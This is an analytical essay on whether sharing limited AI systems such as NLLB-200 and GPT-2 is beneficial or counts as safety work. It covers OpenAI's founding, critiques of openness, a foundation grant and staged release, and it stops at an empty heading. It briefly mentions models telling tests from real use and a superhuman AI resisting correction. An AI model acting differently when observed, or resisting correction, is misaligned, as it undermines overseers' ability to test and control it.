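# Is building and widely sharing limited AI systems beneficial, and is it AI safety work?

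## Two questions about limited AI systems

A limited artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that is far from able to cause a catastrophe or escape human control, either because it handles only a narrow range of tasks or because its general ability is low. Examples include spam filters, speech recognition and translation software. Companies, universities and volunteers build many such systems and often give them away. One question is whether building and sharing these systems does good on the whole. Another is whether it counts as AI safety work, meaning work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, and so has a claim to the money that donors and governments set aside for that work.

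Building a safe AI system is not necessarily safety work, though the two are easy to confuse. A system may be harmless simply because it cannot do much, and that does not show anyone how to make a powerful system harmless.

### Models, weights and alignment

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence in English, into an output, such as the same sentence in Igbo. The function's behavior depends on a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal on how developers should release models, describes weights as the numbers that set how much importance the model gives to different aspects of its input. Developers find these numbers by training the model rather than entering them by hand. They run the model on an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one,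 shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this over an enormous number of examples. They can then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller collection of material to suit it to a particular use.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it. A developer may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or it may publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such releases usually leave out the training data and training software, so the popular term "open source" is mostly inaccurate. The framework also stresses that release is irreversible, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

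Training also explains why alignment is a problem. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Training pushes a model towards a high score, but the score is only a stand-in for what people intend, and the two can differ. When they differ in a translation program, the result is a bad translation. Superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field, is a graver worry because people might have no way to correct it once it was acting on the wrong aim.

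### A free translation system

*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 202 languages. The team, mostly at Meta, published the weights, the code and much of the data. The largest version has 54.5 billion parameters. The team also trained versions of about 600 million parameters to imitate it, so that people with modest computers could use them. The model scored 44 percent higher than the previous best on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one.

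The case for doing this came partly from interviews with 44 native speakers of poorly served languages. More than half feared that their languages would become endangered without sustained effort, and an Igbo speaker said that better translation would let more people produce knowledge in Igbo. Most of those interviewed were immigrants living in the United States and Europe, and about a third worked in technology, so their views may not represent those of people in their home countries. The team then built a smaller model for the tool that Wikipedia editors use to draft translations of existing articles, concentrating on languages that the tool did not support or served badly.

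Translation also has measurable economic value. *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, by Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, found that a new translation system on eBay raised exports on the platform by 10.9 percent. According to MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, making the world 26 percent smaller would have increased trade in the goods studied by the same amount. eBay was using its own software on its own site, so the figure measures the value of translation, not of giving a translation model away. Still, it makes large benefits believable.

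None of this lowers any danger from AI. A better translator from English into Kinyarwanda does not help anyone detect or stop a powerful system that is pursuing the wrong aim. Costa-jussà and colleagues do use the word "safety", but they use it for a check on whether the model inserts toxic words into its translations. Whether such a check makes a project AI safety work depends on how broadly one defines the term, and people define it very differently.

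### What "weak" can mean

An older name for limited systems is "weak AI", and people use it for at least three different properties. (The philosopher John Searle's "weak AI" belongs to a dispute about whether a computer program could have a mind, which is a different matter.)

A system can be weak in the sense of being narrow, or doing only one kind of task, and still do that task very well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades AI systems separately on performance and generality. The scheme classes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. A program that did nothing but design poisons, and did it superbly, would also be narrow, but it would not be limited in the sense of posing no danger of catastrophe.

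How narrow a system is is a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria that researchers use, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" with nothing in between, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Machine translation supports their criticism. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the models in *Omnilingual MT*, a successor to NLLB-200 that covers more than 1,600 languages, by specialising Llama 3, a general language model. The finished models have a narrow purpose, but the team also regards them as a general-purpose multilingual base that others could train further for uses such as reasoning and conversation.

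"Weak" can also describe a system that attempts almost any task but does most of them worse than a skilled person. Morris and colleagues graded the general systems of around 2024 as "Emerging", below "Competent", which would require matching the median skilled adult across most tasks. But a single grade doesn't show how much a system's ability varies between tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe general-purpose capabilities as "jagged", noting that leading systems reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A general system may therefore be below human level on average but well above it in the field where misuse would be worst.

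Finally, people call a model weak when it is behind the frontier, meaning less capable than the best general models of the day. Whether a model is weak in this sense can change over time even if the model doesn't. This sense is also the most likely to mislead, because it describes how far a model trails the frontier, not how capable it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models behind the leading closed ones at only several months. Suppose the lag is six months, and a developer promises never to publish a model closer to the frontier than that. If the best closed models become able to cause a catastrophe in January, the developer can publish an equally capable model in July and keep its promise. Staying behind the frontier delays the release of dangerous capabilities, which may be valuable, but it doesn't limit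 how capable the released models can eventually be.

So whether a system counts as limited depends on what it can do, regardless of how it ranks against its competitors. A model near the frontier one year may count as limited, while one far behind the frontier some years later may be too capable to qualify.

### Four effects of sharing

Whether it is beneficial to share a system depends on four effects, which can pull in different directions.

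Direct benefit is what people gain by using the system, compared with what they would have used otherwise. NLLB-200 would be the first model designed to translate the languages of many of the communities in question, while speakers of languages that other services already covered gain only the difference in quality. Other researchers also gain, because they don't have to repeat the work. Costa-jussà and colleagues estimate that the whole project emitted about 104 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 8 of them from training the final model. Most of the emissions came from preparing data, experimenting and evaluating, and a team that started from nothing would have to repeat much of that work. They also concede that open release does not by itself give equal access, because running the models takes equipment and skills that many places lack.

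Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the system. The relevant risk is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A scammer gains little from one more French translation system but can reach new victims with the first system to handle a language, so the added risk is greatest for much the same languages as the added benefit. Costa-jussà and colleagues list scams, misinformation and hate speech among the dangers, and warn that a group that becomes more visible online also becomes easier to watch and censor. They hope the same models will help extend existing detectors of phishing and hate speech to the newly covered languages.

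A developer who releases a model's weights also has to consider how others might modify it. The Singapore document recommends testing such models after malicious fine-tuning, and adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. NLLB-200 is a harmless example of how much fine-tuning can do. When the team trained it further on small collections of chat messages, its score on chrF++, another automatic measure of translation quality, rose by 7.7 points. Both a charity that answers messages from refugees and a fraudster could fine-tune the model this way.

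Acceleration means causing dangerous AI systems to exist sooner. A limited system cannot be one of these, but the work behind it may help someone else build one. Other developers can reuse published methods. NLLB-200, for example, uses a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, and developers of general language models use the same design. A successful product may also attract investment to the field or prompt a rival to hurry. The effect of any single translation model is probably tiny, and nobody has a good way to measure it. It still deserves attention because the possible harm is much larger than any a translation model could do directly.

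Sharing limited AI systems may help people prepare for stronger ones. Researchers can examine real models, companies can find out how their products fail, and governments can practise writing rules while mistakes do less harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly, and experience with released systems is one source of that evidence. The weak point of this argument is that the lessons may not apply to stronger systems. Bengio and colleagues also observe that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Procedures that people developed on models without this ability may give them false confidence when they apply them to models that have it.

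These four have no common unit, so they can't be added up. Direct benefit arrives soon and people can count some of it, while acceleration and preparation concern systems that do not exist yet. Direct benefit also has no bearing on whether a project is safety work, because a project can do a great deal of good this way while leaving the danger from AI unchanged or even slightly higher.

### Differential progress

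The idea of differential progress offers a way to compare acceleration with preparation. The reference entry *Differential progress* defines it as speeding up progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. The entry traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a version for technology as an alternative to slowing all technology down. For AI, it means improving safety or defence relative to dangerous capabilities, not just alongside them.

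An invented example shows why "relative" matters. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI system will arrive in 2032 and a reliable way to control it will arrive in 2034, leaving two years of exposure. A project that brings the control method forward to 2033 and the dangerous system forward to 2031 has made real progress on safety, but the exposure still lasts two years and starts sooner. If the project had brought only the control method forward, it would have halved the exposure. A project's safety results alone therefore cannot show whether it made differential progress, because that also depends on how the project changed the dangerous system's arrival date.

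*Differential technology development* (2022) names three kinds of technology that may be worth advancing early: defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes for a riskier technology. Its everyday example is governments' existing preference for low-emission technologies. Someone could justify a translation model as a substitute, though it is plainly not a defence against dangerous AI. Alastruey and colleagues report that their specialised models of 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat a 70-billion-parameter general model at translation. If narrow tools did such jobs better and more cheaply, fewer people would need powerful general systems for them. But the specialised models were themselves adapted from a general one, so the demand for general models remains.

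To apply the principle, people must foresee what a technology will do and have some influence over when it arrives. *Differential technology development* concludes that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread quite far. Another difficulty is that a remedy may depend on the technology whose harms it addresses. Delaying the technology then delays the remedy too, so slowing down looks wise before the technology exists but unwise afterwards.

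### What the label steers

Whether a project is called AI safety work matters even when everyone agrees on what it does, because people act on the name. If a foundation pays for a translation model from a fixed AI safety budget, it has less left for alignment research, but its accounts show the same total under "safety". The translation model may well be worth funding, and a budget for education or development could pay for it without that confusion.

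The safety label also attracts recruits. Someone who has just become worried about advanced AI will look for organisations that say they work on safety, and may end up spending years on ordinary product development. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* made both complaints in 2017 against OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, while granting that it is good to share AI work that is nowhere near superintelligence. Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting work that mainly advances capabilities as progress on safety. Applying the label too strictly also does harm, because it can cut off funds for unglamorous work that reduces danger.

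Most people cannot inspect an AI system and have to rely on what others say about it. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and hold back its use. If a product labeled as AI safety work caused harm, people would probably also doubt other work with that label, including work that deserved the label.

Regulation makes the definition of safety work more important. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. Once a law requires safety work, a loose definition would let a company comply by doing what it was going to do anyway.

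## OpenAI's founding plan and the objection of 2017

In December 2015 a group of technology investors and researchers founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory intended to protect people from dangerous AI by sharing AI widely. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. They treated giving AI away and making AI safe as one task. Ben Hoffman, a blogger who attacked the plan in 2017, thought giving limited AI away was an excellent idea but calling it safety work was a serious mistake.

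### What OpenAI promised

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without any need to earn money for shareholders. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and it would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

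Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, called the AI of 2015 impressive but narrow. They expected researchers to keep removing its limits until, in the extreme case, it matched people at virtually every intellectual task. OpenAI was therefore promising to share a whole line of research that began with harmless systems, and only the early results were sure to be limited.

The announcement on OpenAI's website now calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording was "as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced the press release with those words in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them from OpenAI's website a day later. With the word "safely", OpenAI could hold back a dangerous result and still keep its promise.

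In private, the founders did plan to withhold some work. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that became public through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source and which not to. In November, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

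### Why the founders thought sharing was protective

They assumed that nobody could prevent advanced AI. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that stopping humanity from developing it was almost definitely impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Google owned DeepMind, which many people then considered the leading AI laboratory. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, and his draft of the launch announcement warned against concentrating the power of digital intelligence.

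The journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI would also empower a villain if it gave its work to everyone. *Should AI Be Open?* (Scott Alexander, 2015) quotes Altman's answer. Altman said that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else went wrong, nothing could counteract it. Brockman told a fact-checker from *Wired* much the same thing in March 2016, though he added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

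This argument works only if sharing AI actually spreads power and if spread power is safer than concentrated power. The second condition holds only if people can control the systems they own and defenders can usually beat an attacker who has similar tools. For example, if one laboratory in a thousand used a shared method to start an epidemic and the rest needed a year to make a vaccine, their good intentions would not cancel out the harm.

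The argument also has little to do with limited systems. A company with a monopoly on speech recognition could overcharge for it but could not use it to rule anyone. A monopoly on AI is frightening only when the AI is powerful, which is also when giving it to everyone becomes dangerous. So the founders had a reason to share the AI they hoped to build eventually, but much less of a safety reason to share what they could build in 2016.

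### Alexander's case against openness

Alexander replied to the founders six days after the launch. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give him a lead long enough to test in. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he has, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful person with enough computers determines when the AI is first switched on.

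Alexander's worry depended on two assumptions. The first was a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from feeble to superhuman AI. He pointed out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. If the step from animal to human intelligence is so small, engineers might make it mostly by adding hardware. The second assumption was that AI would be hard to control. Despite years of work by excellent engineers and tens of millions of users, Google Maps still occasionally directed people off a cliff. Google could patch the program, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist the patch. Alexander accepted that if progress was slow and control easy, OpenAI's approach would make sense.

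He then considered how a monopoly might go wrong and found nothing as bad as extinction. Rivals overtook Microsoft even though it had dominated software. Governments break up companies that grow too strong. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved faster than the government could react, and in that case giving the research to everyone would be reckless.

That last step is convincing for a sudden jump but much less so for gradual change. A company could gain power over many years while a government did nothing or actively helped it, and a government could itself be the monopolist. Alexander's precedent for a state with sole control of a terrible technology was the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons for a few years and mostly did not exploit them, but one fortunate case is weak evidence.

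The essay did reach OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who had linked to it and asked for counter-arguments. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. He agreed that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

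Sutskever still thought that sharing everything was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, but the reason he gave was recruitment. His email was short, and Brockman was still making the safety argument to *Wired* two months later, so we can't conclude that the founders had abandoned it. But OpenAI's public wording changed too. At launch it had spoken of distributing AI itself, and by June, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and distributing its benefits widely. A company can spread the benefits of AI by offering cheap access while keeping the weights and methods to itself. That may do a great deal of good, but it leaves the company in control, which was the concern behind the argument about monopoly.

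### Bostrom on openness now and later

Alexander had compared two extreme futures. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separated the effects of openness by when they would occur and reached different conclusions for different periods. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing ideas as promptly as practicable.

Bostrom thought almost any form of openness desirable in the short term. Using an algorithm doesn't use it up, so free release lets more people benefit at very little cost. The gain would be modest, since the field already published so much. Over a longer period, a law that forced every developer to be open might reduce investment, because developers would earn less from their inventions. Investment would be less of a concern if a single laboratory chose openness out of altruism, and he guessed that this would probably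 speed up progress. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the near and medium term.

He asked how openness would affect alignment in the long term, and how it would affect the problem of getting the people who hold advanced AI to use it for the common good. He thought that speeding up AI mattered less to these problems than making the race closer. When everyone has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind somebody less careful. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

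Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Laboratories that share code are also more likely to build similar systems with the same flaw, so openness could reduce the variety the founders were counting on.

In his analysis, whether openness spreads power at all depends on what is scarce. In his simple model of the case where ideas are scarce, building advanced AI takes k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at an average rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a team of n people finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). If each side has to find every idea for itself, the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

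If a team has ten people and ry is 0.1, then p is about 0.095 and q about 0.63. The team is therefore 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one idea, but about 290 times as likely to find three. If researchers elsewhere publish two of the three, only one is left to find, and the team's advantage falls back to 6.6. Openness would then help small groups, including a group that nobody else is watching. But if computing power is what's scarce, free ideas leave the advantage with whoever can buy the most computers. Neither outcome is the balance among many equals that the founders described.

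Bostrom did find long-term benefits in openness. Builders easily deceive themselves about the safety of their own system, so letting outsiders examine it may help safety more than capabilities. He favored openness about safety methods and a laboratory's goals in both the short and the long term. He also suggested that early openness might become a habit or a commitment that is hard to break, so sharing weak systems could matter in the long term too. Rivals who expect to share the gains even if they lose have less reason to hurry. But the habit of openness could also lead a laboratory to publish something it shouldn't. He called the analysis preliminary, and it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements.

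### Hoffman's dilemma

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, written early in 2017, Hoffman argued that the plan was bad whether or not OpenAI's research would lead towards superintelligence, which he did not claim to know.

Suppose first that OpenAI would become a credible rival to DeepMind. DeepMind had been comfortably ahead, so it could have stopped to check its work when it came near something dangerous. With a credible rival, stopping would risk that lead. Each laboratory trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip safety steps to finish first, and when one hurries, the other gets scared and hurries too. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help more competitors enter, some of whom might not care about safety at all.

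Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead to superintelligence. In that case, sharing it would not do that harm, but OpenAI would draw money and recruits away from alignment by presenting ordinary capabilities research as a route to safe superintelligence.

He said that by sharing its work OpenAI could create "a fantastic public good", as long as its research was not dangerously close to superintelligence. He also credited several people there with real safety research, including his former housemate Paul Christiano. But he did not see why sharing AI and researching safety belonged in one organisation. His second complaint would not have applied to a charity that described its work as giving away useful software and left alignment to a separate institute.

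His two complaints need different evidence. The complaint about racing holds only if OpenAI changed the behavior of other developers, several of which were large companies already competing for the same researchers. The complaint about diversion holds only if OpenAI's money and staff would otherwise have gone to alignment. That is doubtful for most of the founding donors, who might have spent their money on something else. It is much more plausible for a gift from a budget for reducing risks from AI, like the one OpenAI received in March 2017.

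### The 30 million dollar grant

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky ran and that mainly gave away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. According to Hoffman, the sum was larger than the foundation's recent grants to four AI risk organisations combined.

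OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. The foundation instead proposed general support, which a recipient can spend on any of its work. The foundation described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art.

The foundation openly said that it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money itself. Only a handful of laboratories were trying to build transformative AI, and if such AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit roughly once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. The foundation also hoped that involvement with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and open up careers in it.

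The foundation also had doubts. When OpenAI launched, the foundation had disagreed with its emphasis on broad distribution, which might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for instance if laboratories turned out to need to keep major breakthroughs secret. OpenAI's later statements had since removed any clear disagreement. Even so, in listing the questions it would ask before renewing the grant, the foundation left open whether OpenAI was already a positive force for safety or whether Karnofsky's involvement was helping it become one.

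The foundation's own disclosures make its judgement harder to take at face value. Christiano and Dario Amodei, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best placed to advise the foundation against the grant therefore worked for the recipient, though none of this proves that the decision was wrong.

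A few weeks later, Hoffman (2017) returned to the subject in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. People had called the seat cheap because the $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the billion dollars that donors had pledged. Hoffman thought the low price was the problem, because if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a foundation known for its concern about AI risk. A reader objected that pledged money is not yet available to spend, so the grant might matter a good deal financially. Hoffman answered that in that case the foundation was substantially enlarging an organisation that increased the risk.

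Figures published later support the reader. OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The $30 million grant was more than a fifth of the total, which was roughly $135 million. So besides gaining a board seat and lending its name, the foundation paid for a sizeable part of a laboratory that mostly did capabilities research. The grant can count as safety spending only if the benefit of Karnofsky's influence outweighed the time lost because of that research.

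### Three replies

Some readers of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* thought Hoffman had misread OpenAI's purpose. In their view, it existed to stop a company or a nationalistic government from gaining an unstoppable lead and using it to dominate everyone else, and was never meant to solve alignment. This is a good reply to the complaint about diversion, since tyranny through AI is also a harm from AI, and preventing it could reasonably count as safety work. But the reply holds only if OpenAI would make such a monopoly less likely. It also doesn't address the race, and another reader pointed out that serious competitors have a better chance of agreeing to hold back when there are fewer of them.

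Other readers hoped that, if OpenAI was going to exist anyway, more people like Christiano on its staff would make it more careful. This is close to the foundation's own reasoning. But careful people are usually also capable, and an engineer who joins to promote caution but spends most of the week improving models may do more to speed up the laboratory's work than to make it careful.

A third group expected weak systems to teach useful lessons. One reader argued that any powerful AI would be the last of many versions, most of which people would have run freely while they were still too weak to do harm. Alexander had already argued that tests on an AI about as clever as a cow may reveal little about a superhuman one, especially if developers move quickly from one to the other. AI development since 2015 has gone through many intermediate systems, which fits the reader's view better than the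 idea of a leap within a single month. This is some evidence for learning from weak systems, though it can't show that later steps will also be gradual.

### When harmless research becomes the base for something else

Hoffman's dilemma divides research into two kinds, depending on whether it leads towards superintelligence. But some research may look harmless and produce only harmless systems for years, then become the foundation of powerful general ones. During those years, nobody would know which kind it was.

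Hoffman saw part of the difficulty, writing that applying known techniques to new fields was clearly off the path to superintelligence, while more general research might plausibly be on it. Much AI research is of the general kind. Bostrom explained that work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI, was exciting precisely because it sought solutions that carry over from task to task. Hoffman's readers disagreed about whether machine learning was general. One insisted that it was not general at all, since each model worked only for the task it was built to fit. Another replied that basically the same technique was handling many of those narrow tasks.

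Later events supported the second reader's view. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that they tested mainly on machine translation, a harmless use. OpenAI then built its GPT series of general language models on it. By 2024 OpenAI could point to narrow, useful jobs that one of these general models, GPT-4, was doing. A hospital operator used it to put surgical consent forms into simpler English, and Iceland used it to help preserve Icelandic.

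Hoffman's preferred guess, that this research was not on the path to very powerful AI, therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2017. His approval of sharing limited systems still holds up, but it does not necessarily extend to the general methods behind them, which other laboratories can reuse in stronger systems. One of his readers made this kind of complaint about Gym and Universe, OpenAI's free tools for training and comparing AI systems, and guessed that they had made the world slightly worse by slightly speeding up progress.

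Still, keeping every general method secret would have deprived the world of most of the benefits of AI, and safety researchers use the same methods as everyone else. OpenAI's openness was also not responsible for the transformer, which Google published. The case shows how hard it is to judge research by the first systems it produces, but it does not establish how much OpenAI's own sharing accelerated anything.

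### What became of the plan

By early 2017, according to OpenAI, the founders had concluded that advanced AI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. Late that year they and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of it, control the board initially and be chief executive. The others refused because they thought giving one person absolute control would go against the mission. He left in February 2018. In a later timeline, OpenAI says it created its "capped-profit" company in March 2019 and Musk created a competing company, xAI, in March 2023. OpenAI published these accounts while Musk was suing it, so they are one party's version.

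Musk alleged that OpenAI had effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported. OpenAI answered with Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", and said that it was fulfilling its mission by giving broad access to its tools, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people used.

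The direct benefit is probably large, since so many people use a free product. But as protection against concentrated power, the plan faced the second of Bostrom's cases. Computing power was scarce, so free ideas could not put everyone on an equal footing, and OpenAI itself needed investment on a scale that only a few companies could match. The founders did resist one form of concentration by turning down Musk's terms.

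OpenAI also gave rise to competitors, including xAI and Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Someone who mainly fears monopoly would think the founders of OpenAI achieved part of what they wanted, since several leading laboratories are better than one, while someone who mainly fears a race would see the outcome Hoffman warned about.

The record on influence from inside is mixed at best. Open Philanthropy held its board seat for a few years. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days because most of the staff had threatened to leave. A board seat evidently gives much less power over a laboratory than the formal rules suggest, at least when employees and investors side with the chief executive.

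In January 2023, Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought that OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He judged the grant separately, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not count it among the foundation's worse grants. He was judging his own decision, and he has since gone to work at Anthropic, as Wiblin mentioned when introducing a later interview with him.

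Most of his defence depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. If a less careful laboratory would have done the same things at about the same time, OpenAI did little harm and added some caution. If nobody would have done them for several more years, its founders took away time that alignment researchers needed, and it is hard to see what Karnofsky could have done on the board to make up for that.

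## Releasing language models step by step, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Some of OpenAI's early defenders expected weak AI systems to teach people how to handle stronger ones. OpenAI has since made this a policy called iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger systems so that its staff and the public can learn from each. The policy implies that releasing a limited system is itself a safety measure, which is a stronger claim than that such systems are useful and do little harm. If that is right, an AI company makes the world safer simply by selling its products. OpenAI first tried something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, which it mostly withheld at first.

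### Four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model. Given the start of a text, it estimates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and announced it in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version at first and released the others over the next nine months.

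| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post about GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Larger versions of GPT-2 generally write more coherent text, so OpenAI could study a smaller one and use what it found to decide about releasing the next. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to have time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Meanwhile, people found good uses for the released versions. Programmers built tools that complete code, Grammarly published research on using GPT-2 to correct grammar, and others made games and poetry with it.

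To look for misuse, OpenAI's staff monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November the staff had still seen no sign of anyone writing code to use it for spam or phishing. But forums mostly reveal amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, so the monitoring was reasonable evidence about ordinary spammers but almost none about the people most able to do harm. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

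Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how believable GPT-2's writing was. They gave three versions of the model the opening of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations from each and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75 percent, statistically similar to real articles. Picking the best samples by hand makes a model's writing look better than it usually is, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with an automatic filter. The gap between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter versions was again larger than the gap between the 774-million-parameter version and the largest one. By this measure, OpenAI's release of the 774-million-parameter version in August added more risk than the final release in November.

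### Detecting the model's writing

OpenAI also worked on software to recognise GPT-2's text. Its simplest detector checked which words and pairs of words a text contained. On a test where people had written half the samples, the detector was right 88 percent of the time with text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74 percent with text from the largest. OpenAI then adapted RoBERTa, a language model of a different design, and reached about 95 percent on the largest.

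Even if a detector is right 95 percent of the time, most of the messages it flags can be human-written. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages on a website are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 machine-written messages and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 84 percent of the flagged messages would be human-written. A detector that rarely flags human text can be more useful, even if it misses most machine text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism and extremism, found that an existing detector, GROVER, behaved this way on text from versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on extremist writing. If GROVER flags even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, investigators have grounds to suspect that a language model is being used.

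OpenAI's detection research also tested, on a small scale, whether experience with weak systems prepares people for strong ones. Detectors trained on text from larger versions of GPT-2 worked well on text from smaller versions, but detectors trained on text from smaller versions did worse on text from larger ones. A detector trained only on text from the small model released in February would have been least reliable on text from the largest model, released in November.

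"Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced GROVER, had argued that releasing text generators helps defenders because a generator is the best detector of its own writing. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since RoBERTa, which is not a generator, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size. To train such a detector, a defender needs samples of the generator's text but not the generator itself. OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, while still withholding the two largest. So at least some of the defensive benefit did not depend on releasing the models that caused concern.

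### What the delay achieved

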